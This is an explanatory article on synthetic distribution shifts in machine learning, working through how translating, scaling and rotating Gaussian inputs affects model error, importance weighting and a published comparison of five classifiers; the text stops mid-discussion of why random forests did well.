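# Translated, scaled and rotated Gaussian inputs as tests of machine-learning robustness

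## What are synthetic distribution shifts, and what do translation, scaling and rotation change?

Machine-learning models are usually tested on data from the same source as their training data, but the data they are later used on is different. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of that later data. Most shifts are accidental, and nobody knows their exact size. In a synthetic distribution shift, a researcher creates the difference deliberately. The researcher chooses how the inputs are distributed and labeled, trains a model on the resulting data, then changes the distribution by a known amount and measures the model's accuracy again.

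Synthetic shifts are easier to control but less realistic. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) divides existing test sets into unrealistic ones with a known severity of shift and realistic ones about whose shift almost nothing is known. Data drawn from Gaussian distributions are an extreme case of the first kind. They don't resemble real data, such as hospital records, but one can often calculate by hand what a shift should do before running any model.

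### Inputs, and the rule that labels them

For example, a model might predict type 2 diabetes from a person's age and weight. These two values together are the input, x, and the label, y, records whether the person has the disease. The patients of the clinic that supplied the data make up the training distribution, and the patients of the town where doctors later use the model make up the test distribution. The labelling rule, P(y|x), is the probability of each label at a given input, such as the share of fifty-year-olds weighing 90 kilograms who have diabetes. This rule is a property of the real or made-up world, which the model only tries to approximate.

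If the town is full of pensioners, the inputs are older, but a person of a given age and weight has the same risk as before. This is called covariate shift, where "covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs at a given input stays the same. Friedman and Chowers mention an example from photography, where the focal lengths people favour may change over the years but a picture of a dog is still labelled a dog.

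Conditional shift is a change in the labelling rule. *Robustness of Classifiers to Changing Environments* (Abbasian, Drummond and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of type-2 diabetes, which was once called adult-onset diabetes but then began to appear in alarming numbers in children. A model that had learned that twelve-year-olds almost never have the disease would now underestimate their risk, even if the age distribution of patients had not changed.

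Real distribution shifts tend to change both the inputs and the rule that links inputs to labels. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2007) describes a breast-cancer model built on data from women who attend screening. These women are older than the general population, which biases the inputs. Many of them were also screened in the previous three years, so they have less undetected disease than other women of the same age, which biases the rule.

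Papers use the terms for these shifts inconsistently. Friedman and Chowers use "concept shift" for a change in the rule. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, define "concept drift" as a change in both the inputs and the rule, but also use the term for translations that leave the rule unchanged. It is therefore safer to classify a shift by what the experiment does to P(y|x) than by the name the paper gives it.

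### What the transformation does to a Gaussian cloud

The Gaussian or normal distribution is the bell curve, which adult heights follow fairly closely. With two measurements, say height and weight, the bell becomes a cloud of points, dense in the middle and thinning outwards in ovals. Two things fix the cloud completely. The mean μ says where its centre lies. The covariance matrix Σ, a table with the variance of each measurement on the diagonal and the covariances off it, fixes how wide the cloud is and which way it leans. The shorthand is N(μ, Σ), and in d dimensions the density at a point x is

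p(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)) / ((2π)^(d/2) · |Σ|^(1/2)),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The standard Gaussian, N(0, I), has its centre at the origin, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations, so in two dimensions it is perfectly round.

Translation, scaling and rotation fit into one formula:

x′ = RSx + t.

It reads from right to left. The scaling matrix S has a positive factor for each axis on its diagonal and stretches the cloud along the axes. The rotation matrix R turns the result about the origin. The vector t then slides everything to a new place. If x follows N(μ, Σ), then x′ follows a Gaussian too, with

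μ′ = RSμ + t and Σ′ = RSΣSᵀRᵀ.

| Change | New mean | New covariance | Starting from N(0, I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: x + t | μ + t | Σ | N(t, I) |
| Scaling: Sx | Sμ | SΣSᵀ | N(0, S²) |
| Rotation: Rx | Rμ | RΣRᵀ | N(0, I) |

Translation changes only the mean. Scaling and rotation can change the covariance, and they also move the mean unless it is at the origin. For example, rotating a cloud centred at (3, 0) by 90 degrees counterclockwise moves its centre to (0, 3). Scaling multiplies the standard deviation along each axis by that axis's factor, so it multiplies the variance by the factor squared. Doubling the first axis of a standard Gaussian gives that axis a variance of 4.

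Rotation does not change a standard Gaussian, as the last cell of the table shows, so it affects the inputs only if they are stretched first. Bayram and Ahmed, who compared five classifiers on Gaussian inputs, stretch a standard Gaussian by 2 and √3, which gives variances of 4 and 3, and then rotate it by 45 degrees. The result has a variance of 3.5 on both axes and a covariance of 0.5, which is a weak correlation of one seventh.

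(Their formula for the scaling step, Σ′ = SSΣ, is right only for uncorrelated inputs. On a cloud that already leans it yields a lopsided table that is not a covariance matrix at all. They always start from N(0, I), so their own numbers come out correct, but anyone who reuses the recipe on correlated data needs SΣSᵀ.)

Gaussians are a common choice for these tests because a Gaussian stays Gaussian when it is translated, scaled or rotated, so the shifted distribution is as simple to describe as the original. The density ratio measures how much more likely an input is under the test distribution than under the training distribution. It has an explicit formula for Gaussians because both densities do, whereas for real photographs it can only be estimated, often badly. For example, if the training distribution is a standard Gaussian and the test distribution is the same Gaussian shifted three units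 along the first axis, the ratio is exp(3x₁ − 4.5), which equals 1 halfway between the two centres and about 90 at the new centre.

Researchers still use synthetic shifts, at least to check theory, and can adjust each shift with a parameter. The simulations in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) draw training inputs from a five-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero. One series of tests raises the mean of the target inputs step by step while keeping both covariances fixed at the identity matrix I. Another holds both means at zero and varies the covariance, with 200 repetitions at each setting. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026), a theoretical study of how well learned features separate new classes, checks its predictions on Gaussian test clouds, using a translation parameter that runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and small random rotations.

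### Redrawing the inputs or moving the labelled points

The formula defines the shifted inputs but not their labels. Papers often conflate two ways of assigning those labels, although the two methods test different things.

One way to create a shift is to draw new inputs from the transformed Gaussian, N(μ′, Σ′), and label each one by applying the original labelling rule at its own position. The result is covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes but the rule doesn't. Bayram and Ahmed use this method with several rules, one of which is P(y = +1 | x) = ½(1 + tanh(min(0, x₁) + 4x₂)), and apply the same rule to the training and shifted inputs.

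The other recipe is moving. The researcher takes test points that already have labels, changes their coordinates, and leaves each label attached to its point. A point that arrives at x′ then carries the label it earned at its old address, so the rule in the new data is

P′(y | x′) = P(y | (RS)⁻¹(x′ − t)).

This equals the old rule only when the map happens to carry the old rule onto itself, and usually it does not.

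A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the inputs follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, the label is the sign of x₁, and the model has learned this rule perfectly. Suppose we then rotate the inputs by 45 degrees.

Rotating N(0, I) leaves it unchanged, so inputs redrawn after a rotation come from the same distribution as before. The old rule still labels them, and the model still scores 100%.

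When the points rotate and keep their labels, the true boundary rotates with them, but the model's boundary stays vertical. After a 45-degree rotation, the two lines divide the plane into two wedges of 45 degrees and two of 135, and the model is wrong everywhere inside the narrower pair. Because the cloud is round, each wedge holds a share of the points proportional to its angle. For a rotation by an angle θ (in radians, up to π), the two wrong wedges together hold 2θ/2π = θ/π of the points, so accuracy is 1 − θ/π. The accuracy of a model that was perfect on the original points therefore falls to 75% at 45 degrees, 50% (no better than chance) at 90 degrees, and 0% at 180 degrees.

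The inputs follow N(0, I) before and after the rotation, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and a monitoring system that looks only at inputs would detect no change. The whole loss of 25 points comes from conditional shift. Yet "we rotated the test inputs by 45 degrees" describes both experiments equally well.

In the same example, the rule still works if the points are stretched along either axis or moved up or down, because the sign of x₁ doesn't change. But moving them one unit to the right moves the correct boundary with them. About 34% of the points then lie between the old boundary and the new one, where the old rule classifies them as positive although their labels are negative.

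Selecting points unevenly can also produce covariate shift, without any map. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) starts from one large pool of five-dimensional Gaussian inputs and assigns each point to the training or test set with a probability that depends only on x. The rule for the outcome is explicitly the same in both sets, so the covariate shift is genuine. After this selection, the inputs in each set are no longer exactly Gaussian, which makes them somewhat less convenient to work with.

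### The two-moons tests

Researchers in domain adaptation, which tries to carry a model from one distribution to another, have rotated the "two moons" data set for over a decade. This toy data set is not Gaussian. It consists of two interleaving half circles in the plane, one per class, with a little random noise. In the code printed in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (2026), one line multiplies the points by a rotation matrix and the next copies the labels, so each point keeps its class. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) also transforms labelled moons, enlarging them by 10% and rotating them by 18 degrees per unit of shift.

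In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use transformed moons data to study classifiers that may decline to answer when unsure. They shear the labelled test points, rotate them by 30 degrees, or translate them by (1, −0.5), and call the results "controlled covariate shifts". Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), presents the same experiment, so the two count as one example. *Two stages domain invariant representation learners solve the large co-variate shift* (2024) also describes rotated moons as toy versions of covariate shift.

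A plane has so little room that a transformed moon can land where the other moon was during training. In the data set's usual coordinates, a shift by (1, −0.5) moves the left tip of the lower moon from (0, 0.5) to (1, 0), where the right tip of the upper moon was during training. That point now has the opposite label, so no single rule can fit both the original and the shifted data. Rabanser and Papernot could defend the transformations on the grounds that they preserve "label semantics", since a point from the upper moon still belongs to the upper moon after it moves. This argument works for photographs because a tilted picture of a dog still shows a dog and hardly ever coincides with a training picture of a cat, so one rule can cover both upright and tilted images.

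A fair criterion is whether one boundary could classify both the old and the moved points correctly, and the older papers suggest that this depends on the angle. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) rotated the moons by 35 degrees and trained a network whose boundary classified both samples perfectly, so the old and new labels are at least compatible at that angle. *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation* (2015) tested rotations from 10 to 90 degrees and got nearly optimal results only below 40 degrees. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) went to 50 degrees and succeeded on the rotated moons by accepting some errors on the original ones. The paper takes this as a sign that its methods do not need the "restrictive" assumption of covariate shift. That seems the right reading, although later papers classify the same toy problem as covariate shift.

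The name matters because different kinds of shift need different remedies. Rabanser and Papernot found that their classifiers became confidently wrong as shifts grew. They also found this on altered photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital, so the finding does not depend on the moons data. Their checklist of remedies includes importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples in regions where test inputs are common. Where a moved moon overlaps its neighbour's original position, this would only reinforce the outdated label. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) creates a genuine covariate shift on the same kind of data through biased sampling, without rotation.

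### Where the Gaussian toy problems came from

This history begins with importance weighting. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) asked how to fit a model when the observed inputs are distributed differently from the population's, as happens in sample surveys. For large samples, the best weight when the model's form is wrong is the ratio of the population's input density to the observed input density, while unweighted fitting is best when the form is right.

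Huang and colleagues reuse one of Shimodaira's examples. Training inputs follow N(0.5, 0.5²), test inputs follow N(0, 0.3²), and in both cases y = −x + x³ plus noise. The model is a straight line, which is the wrong form. For Gaussian inputs, the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the curve, −1 + 3E[x²], where E[x²] is the mean of x². The best line therefore slopes upwards on the training inputs (+0.5) and downwards on the test inputs (−0.73), even though the relation between x and y is the same. A cubic model would avoid this problem. The harm comes from combining the shift with a model too simple for the curve, and either one alone would be harmless given enough data.

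Sugiyama and colleagues applied the idea to model selection in 2007. In their regression example, the training inputs follow N(1, 0.5²) and the test inputs follow N(2, 0.25²), so the distribution is both translated and narrowed. The fixed rule is the sinc function, a wavy curve. Ordinary cross-validation estimates the error on held-back training data, which is misleading when the test inputs lie elsewhere. Settings chosen that way gave an average test error of 0.356. Weighting the held-back errors by the density ratio reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best possible choices would have given. They also built a classification problem from pairs of Gaussian clouds, with 500 training points, 500 test points and labels drawn from ½(1 + tanh(x₁ + min(0, x₂))). Bayram and Ahmed's rule, from sixteen years later, is clearly related to this one.

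These early problems all redraw their inputs, and researchers used them to demonstrate a correction method. Work comparing the robustness of ordinary classifiers was separate and had no common test bed. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* (2007) notes that researchers each use their own simulated data. Abbasian and colleagues altered real data sets instead. They trained eight kinds of classifier, then replaced the values of the most informative attributes with random ones in a growing share of the test cases. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a point by its closest training examples, lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy on average, and decision trees lost about 19. Because the attributes changed but the labels did not, this test is closer to moving labelled points than to redrawing inputs, and the resulting ranking of classifiers applies to a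 conditional shift.

In *Assessing the Impact of Changing Environments on Classifier Performance* (2008), Alaiz-Rodríguez and Japkowicz used artificial data to test the belief that simple classifiers withstand change better than complex ones. They found that complex classifiers withstood mild changes in the population better. Under severe changes, or changes in the definition of the classes, all the classifiers deteriorated to about the same extent. In any test of this kind, the changed data may be easier or harder to classify, so a fall in accuracy can come from the new task as well as from a weakness in the model. They devised a separate measure to allow for this.

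## How large is each shift, and how much error does it cause?

For a linear model, the cost of a covariate shift has an exact formula. Suppose the label is a number rather than a class, and the true rule is y = wᵀx plus some noise. Training leaves the model with weights w + δ, which are slightly wrong. At an input x, its prediction is then off by δᵀx, on top of the noise that no model could predict. Squaring this and averaging over test inputs from N(μ, Σ) gives the extra squared error:

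E[(δᵀx)²] = δᵀ E[xxᵀ] δ = δᵀ(Σ + μμᵀ)δ.

The last step holds because the average product of two coordinates equals their covariance plus the product of their means.

If δ = (0.1, 0.3), the model's error in the second input's weight is three times its error in the first's. On the training distribution, a standard Gaussian, the extra error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. A translation by μ adds (δᵀμ)². Moving the inputs by (3, 0) adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.19. Moving them by (0, 3) adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.91. The two translations have the same length, but the second adds nine times as much error.

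Stretching an axis multiplies its contribution to the error by the square of the stretch factor. Doubling the first axis gives 4 × 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.13, and doubling the second gives 0.01 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.37. Rotating the first stretched cloud by 90 degrees produces the second, which raises the error from 0.13 to 0.37 without changing the cloud's size or shape. The error is largest, at 0.40, when the rotation is about 72 degrees counterclockwise and the long axis points along δ.

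A large translation can also leave the error unchanged. Moving the inputs by (3, −1) is a slightly longer shift than the other two, but 0.1 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 0, so the two mistakes cancel and the error stays at 0.10. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, prove a more general result for linear systems that may include unobserved variables. When the mean of a Gaussian cause shifts, the model's squared error is exactly quadratic in the shift, with a "valley" of directions along which it doesn't change. If the cause has d dimensions and starts with mean zero, this valley has d − 1 dimensions. When d is large, most of the length of a translation in a random direction therefore lies along the valley and doesn't change the error.

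The direction of a shift also affects error in nonlinear models. Thams and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise gender in computer-generated faces, then used 31 parameters to change how often attributes such as baldness or lipstick appeared in each gender. They searched for the most damaging shift of a fixed size and found one that lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. All 400 random shifts of the same size did less harm.

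### When direction averages out

In practice δ depends on the training sample, and a new sample would give a different δ. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the average extra error for ordinary least squares with zero-mean Gaussian inputs. With m training points, d inputs and noise variance σ², it is

σ² · tr(Σ_test Σ_train⁻¹) / (m − d − 1),

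where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the training inputs have the same variance in every direction, this average depends only on the total test variance. In two dimensions, doubling the standard deviation along either axis raises that total from 2 to 5 and multiplies the average error by 2.5. The difference between 0.13 and 0.37 disappears from the average because δ is equally likely to point in any direction. An experimenter who reports only averages over many training runs could conclude that the direction of the stretch doesn't matter, although it affects each model's error.

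This averaging fails in two common situations. The first is when the training cloud is already stretched. Suppose its variances are 4 and 1, and the test cloud is the same cloud turned by 90 degrees. The trace is then 1/4 + 4 = 4.25 instead of 2, so the average error more than doubles. This happens because training estimates the weights least precisely along the short axis, and the test inputs vary most in that direction. The second is when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, because its errors then recur in the same places with every new sample.

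### Measures of size disagree

Researchers often report the size of a shift as a single number. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the test inputs. When the training distribution is N(0, I) in d dimensions, it equals

½(tr Σ + μᵀμ − d − ln|Σ|).

Shift sizes are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A translation of (3, 0) has a size of ½ × 9 = 4.5 nats, and doubling one axis gives ½(5 − 2 − ln 4) ≈ 0.81 nats.

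The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far points must move to turn one cloud into the other. The version used here is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance. From N(0, I) to a test cloud with mean μ, it is √(|μ|² + Σᵢ(σᵢ − 1)²), where the σᵢ are the standard deviations along the test cloud's principal axes. The distance is 3 for the translation and 1 for the doubling.

A third measure is the mean square of the density ratio over the training inputs. It determines how well reweighted training data can replace test data.

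| Shift from N(0, I) | Extra error for δ = (0.1, 0.3) | KL divergence (nats) | Wasserstein distance | Mean squared density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translate by (3, 0) | 0.19 | 4.5 | 3 | 8,103 |
| Translate by (0, 3) | 0.91 | 4.5 | 3 | 8,103 |
| Translate by (3, −1) | 0.10 | 5.0 | 3.16 | 22,026 |
| Double the first axis | 0.13 | 0.81 | 1 | infinite |
| Double the second axis | 0.37 | 0.81 | 1 | infinite |
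| Shrink the second axis to a tenth | 0.011 | 1.81 | 0.9 | 7.1 |

The measures rank the shifts differently. Shrinking an axis to a tenth gives a larger KL divergence than doubling it but a smaller Wasserstein distance, and doubling gives the largest mean squared ratio of all the shifts. The KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first, so swapping training and test reduces it from 0.81 to 0.32 for a doubled axis.

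None of the three measures takes the model into account, so none predicts the error. Shrinking the second axis counts as a shift by all three, but it removes nearly nine tenths of this model's error because it concentrates the inputs where the mistake is small. The translation by (3, 0) has more than five times the KL divergence of doubling the second axis but adds a third as much error (0.09 against 0.27). Bayram and Ahmed use a translation of (3, 0) in one experiment and a doubled first axis in another, and which of these is the harder test depends on the model.

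### How much of the shift can importance weighting correct?

Importance weighting, which multiplies each training point's loss by the density ratio w(x), reproduces the test loss exactly on average:

E_train[w(x) · loss(x)] = E_test[loss(x)].

A small number of points may end up with most of the weight, however. Statisticians summarise this by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give an equally precise average. For n points it is

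(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) simulates a software project to study very late finishes. He drew 10,000 simulated projects with average task times four times their usual values, then reweighted them to match the original distribution. The effective sample size was only 4.9, and one project had 43% of the weight.

For large n, the effective size is about n divided by the mean squared density ratio. Under the translation by (3, 0), the squared ratio is exp(6x₁ − 9), which has a mean of e⁹, or about 8,103, over the training inputs. Bayram and Ahmed's 20,000 training points would therefore have an effective size of about 2.5 points from the shifted distribution.

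Doubling an axis gives a worse result, although it looks milder. The ratio is ½exp(3x₁²/8), and its square grows faster than the training density falls, so the mean squared ratio is infinite. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that, for Gaussians in general, the variance of the weights is finite only if the test variance is less than twice the training variance. At a stretch of 1.4 the mean squared ratio is only 3.6, which would leave an effective 5,600 of 20,000 points, but at √2, or about 1.414, it is infinite.

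The paper's experiment suggests that the condition matters in practice. Training and test inputs came from different pairs of Gaussian clouds in the plane, and points inside a circle were labelled positive. When the training clouds were 0.75 times as wide as the test clouds, just inside the limit, weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly. At 0.3 times the width, the learner depended on a few outlying points with very large weights, and its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

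Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) note that the weights have a finite range for discrete distributions but are likely to be unbounded for continuous ones. Thams and colleagues saw this difference in a simulated clinic. Weighting worked well for estimating the effect of changing how often laboratory tests were ordered, because a test is either ordered or not. When they instead shifted the average age, which followed a Gaussian, the estimates became increasingly erratic.

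### Infinite variance is not always the worse case

Weighting usually leaves a larger effective sample for the doubled axis than for the translation, despite what one might conclude from the mean squared ratios. The translation's mean squared ratio of 8,103 comes mostly from inputs near x₁ = 6, where about one training point in a billion falls, so a sample of 20,000 will almost never contain one. In a typical sample of that size, the effective-size formula gives a few dozen points for the translation rather than 2.5, and well over a thousand for the doubled axis, though one extreme point can sharply reduce the second number.

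Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate weighted average needs a sample size of roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, whether or not the variance is finite. Variance is therefore a poor guide here. The required sample is about 90 points for the translation and 2 for the doubled axis, so the translation is harder to correct by this standard.

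These thresholds are very rough because they are sharp only when the logarithm of the ratio varies little. Under the translation, its standard deviation is 3, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 4 to about 1,800 points. The guarantees are also far from practical, since Owen calculates that 95% confidence in a close estimate would require 6.55 × 10¹² times the exponential of the KL divergence in points. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the remaining theoretical gap with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

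Half of the translated test inputs lie beyond x₁ = 3, but on average only 27 of the 20,000 training points do. About 16% of the translated test inputs lie beyond x₁ = 4, where the expected number of training points is 0.6. Reweighting the training points cannot supply labels for a region that contains none of them.

One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in which a higher power corrects more of the shift but makes the result noisier. The best power depends on things the researcher usually doesn't know, including how wrong the model is. Under the translation by (3, 0), taking the square root of the weights raises the effective sample size from 2.5 to about 2,100, but the weighted data are then centred at (1.5, 0), only halfway to the target. When one axis is doubled, raising the weights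 to any power below two thirds gives them a finite variance.

Importance weighting may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict the loss after a shift. Thams and colleagues use the training data to estimate how the loss changes under small shifts, then extrapolate to larger ones with a quadratic curve. Their simplest example predicts the mean of a Gaussian input after a shift. For a shift of 3 and 20,000 points, their variance formulas give a standard error of 3.9 for importance weighting, which is larger than the mean being estimated, and 0.13 for the quadratic method. The quadratic is exact for mean shifts in linear models, but both methods underestimated the loss in their non-linear simulations.

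### Do larger models lose less?

Tripuraneni and colleagues give the most complete exact theory for models more complex than a line. They study random-feature regression, which trains only the output weights of a neural network with one hidden layer. The first set of weights is random and fixed. More random features mean a wider network.

The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero in both training and testing, and only the covariance changes, so the theory covers scaling and rotation but not translation. The labels follow a linear rule plus noise, with weights drawn at random so that no direction is special. The input dimension, the number of training points and the width all go to infinity in fixed proportions. Simulations with 512-dimensional inputs closely matched the resulting formulas.

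Their definition of a hard shift extends the example of the stretched training cloud. For each principal direction of the training cloud, let λ be the training variance and r the test variance along it. A shift is hard if r/λ never rises as λ increases and the total variance does not shrink. The test inputs then vary relatively more in directions where the training inputs varied little. If the total variance stays the same and the label noise is small enough, a harder shift always means a higher error, whatever the network's width.

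The main result about size is for networks with more random features than training points, trained without a ridge penalty (a penalty on large weights). If total variance is unchanged, the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift never grows as these networks widen, and it generally shrinks. Across widths, their error on shifted data is also an exact linear function of their error on unshifted data, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts. This linear relationship does not hold for networks with fewer features than training points.

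The formulas show that a large model's error can still rise substantially under a shift, although these results are sometimes taken to mean that large models are robust. Suppose half of the input directions have variance 4 and half have variance 1, the test distribution swaps them, the noise variance is 1, and there are twice as many training points as input dimensions. The error of ordinary least squares rises from 1.00 before the shift to 2.13 after it. An infinitely wide network with the best ridge penalty does much better, but its error still rises from 0.54 to 0.95. Linear ridge regression on the raw inputs has exactly the same errors as the network, because only linear functions are learnable in this setting and extra width does not let the network learn more. Width helps mainly by moving the network away from the point where the number of features equals the number of training points,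 which is where the error peaks.

The ordering of shifts also applies only when it is the same in every direction. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct two shifts that rearrange the same four variances differently, and which one causes more error depends on the network's width and activation function. With enough label noise, a shift ranked as easier can cause more error than one ranked as harder, although choosing the best ridge penalty restored the expected order in their calculations.

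In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) relax some of the earlier assumptions, allowing arbitrary shifts and non-Gaussian inputs. They find that the best penalty depends on how the labelling rule aligns with the training and test covariances, and that it can be negative, which rewards large weights.

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) separates the few directions that carry most of the signal from the many minor ones. In linear models that fit their training data perfectly, extra parameters increase tolerance to stretching in the minor directions but make no difference in the main ones. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) finds that more parameters can reduce loss under substantial natural shifts, but they also make a model more vulnerable to adversarial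 examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes.

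## Why did random forests come out as the most robust classifier in a Gaussian test?

Exact formulas for error under a shift exist for linear models and a few closely related ones. Most classifiers in everyday use have no such formula, so researchers measure their error experimentally. Bayram and Ahmed did this in April 2023 with five standard classifiers and concluded that random forests were the most robust in two dimensions. Random forests did have a large lead, but much of it comes from the labelling rules Bayram and Ahmed chose and the direction in which they moved the data.

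### Five classifiers, eighteen experiments

The five classifiers draw boundaries in different ways. Logistic regression uses a single straight boundary. A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, which can curve in the method's usual form. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each input within each class and compares the fits. The nearest-neighbour method takes a vote among the closest training points. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which splits the data by a series of thresholds on single inputs, such as "is x₂ above 0.3?".

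Bayram and Ahmed ran all five with the default settings of scikit-learn, a free Python library. Each classifier trained on 20,000 points from a standard Gaussian. It then faced 20,000 fresh points from the same distribution and 20,000 from a shifted one. Four labelling rules gave the probability of a positive label:

- two inputs, tanh: ½(1 + tanh(min(0, x₁) + 4x₂))
- two inputs, sine: ½(1 + sin(min(0, x₁) + 2x₂))
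- four inputs, tanh: ½(1 + tanh(min(0, x₁) − x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄))
- four inputs, sine: ½(1 + sin(min(0, x₁) + 4x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄))

The tanh rules divide the inputs into one positive and one negative region. The sine rules are harder to learn because the sine changes sign repeatedly, which creates alternating positive and negative stripes. With four inputs, each stripe is a little under 0.6 units wide, while the inputs have a standard deviation of 1.

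The main measure was the degradation rate, the percentage of its score that a classifier loses after the shift. For example, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% is a degradation rate of 10%. The table lists the rates for accuracy, with the shifts and rules as given in the paper.

| Experiment | Stated shift | Stated rule | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Random forest | Naive Bayes | Nearest neighbours |
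|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Translate by (3, 0) | tanh | 1.34 | 8.72 | 0.11 | 1.93 | 3.45 |
| 1.2 | Translate by (3, 0) | sine | 3.65 | 3.36 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| 1.3 | Translate by (3, 1) | tanh | 1.10 | 2.23 | 0.52 | 1.58 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 | Translate by (3, 1) | sine | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | Scale by 2 and 1 | tanh | 12.64 | 3.44 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.6 | Scale by 2 and 1 | sine | 11.39 | 5.33 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 0.90 |
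| 1.7 | Scale by √3 and √2 | tanh | 4.33 | 8.12 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| 1.8 | Scale by √3 and √2 | sine | 5.84 | 22.45 | 0.84 | 8.34 | 10.45 |
| 1.9 | Scale by √3 and √2, translate by (3, 1) | tanh | 2.04 | 9.56 | 1.38 | 5.22 | 2.93 |
| 1.10 | Scale by √3 and √2, translate by (3, 1) | sine | 2.34 | 18.08 | 1.63 | 15.51 | 3.02 |
| 1.11 | Scale by 2 and √3, rotate by 45°, translate by (4, −1) | tanh | 14.26 | 25.62 | 0.22 | 13.95 | 14.54 |
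| 1.12 | Scale by 2 and √3, rotate by 45°, translate by (4, −1) | sine | 26.31 | 35.10 | 2.07 | 35.69 | 26.58 |
| 2.1 | Translate by (0, −2, −1, 1) | tanh | 1.92 | 0.24 | 4.41 | 4.57 | 1.52 |
| 2.2 | Translate by (0, −2, −1, 1) | sine | 19.45 | 0.40 | 14.42 | 1.17 | 14.20 |
| 2.3 | Scale by √3, √2, √2, √3 | tanh | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 2.4 | Scale by √3, √2, √2, √3 | sine | 20.21 | 0.56 | 14.95 | 0.50 | 14.07 |
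| 2.5 | As 2.3, then rotate the first two axes by 45° and translate as in 2.1 | tanh | 7.66 | 0.26 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 1.54 |
| 2.6 | As 2.5 | sine | 28.98 | 0.90 | 28.87 | 0.85 | 26.09 |

In two dimensions, the forest lost at most about 2% of its accuracy and had the smallest loss in eleven of the twelve experiments. Logistic regression lost up to 35%, and naive Bayes slightly more. In four dimensions, the forest never had the smallest loss, and it lost up to 29%. The abstract reports degradation rates above 25% "in most cases" in four dimensions, but only three of the thirty accuracy results are that high, all in the last experiment. Most of the higher rates are for another score, the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 for random guessing.

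### Where the errors occurred

Bayram and Ahmed also divided the input space into two regions, one where the density ratio is at most 1 and one where it is above 1. The border between them is the vertical line x₁ = 1.5 when the inputs are translated by (3, 0), and a pair of vertical lines at about x₁ = ±1.36 when the first axis is doubled.

Every classifier was tested on 10,000 points from each region. Most did well in the first region and worse in the second. In experiment 1.12, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 70.9% for the support vector machine and from 98.8% to 70.6% for nearest neighbours. In experiment 2.6, the random forest fell from 91.9% to 60.4%. With a finer split into quarters of the density ratio, accuracy usually fell as the ratio rose.

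This diagnosis is useful because a single accuracy figure can hide a region where the model is close to guessing. But the density ratio measures only how scarce training points are, and scarcity does not always cause errors. In experiment 1.1, the second region holds about 7% of the training points and 93% of the test points, yet the forest was 99.98% accurate there. In experiment 2.1, logistic regression was slightly more accurate in the second region (97.2%) than in the first (96.5%), because its straight boundary continues into areas without data and the true boundary is nearly straight.

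As a remedy, the paper suggests giving all the training points within any one of these regions the same importance weight. This would take less computation than calculating a weight for each point and would avoid enormous individual weights, but like any reweighting, it could not supply missing labels.

### A rule that suits trees

Why, then, did the forest do so well in two dimensions? The paper credits the voting, which it says reduces the bias of individual classifiers. The labelling rules offer a simpler explanation, which the paper does not discuss. (The calculations from here on are also not in the paper, except where the text attributes a figure to it.)

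Both two-dimensional rules contain the term min(0, x₁), which is zero whenever x₁ is positive, so x₁ does not affect the label on that side of the plane. The translation by (3, 0) puts 99.9% of the test points there.

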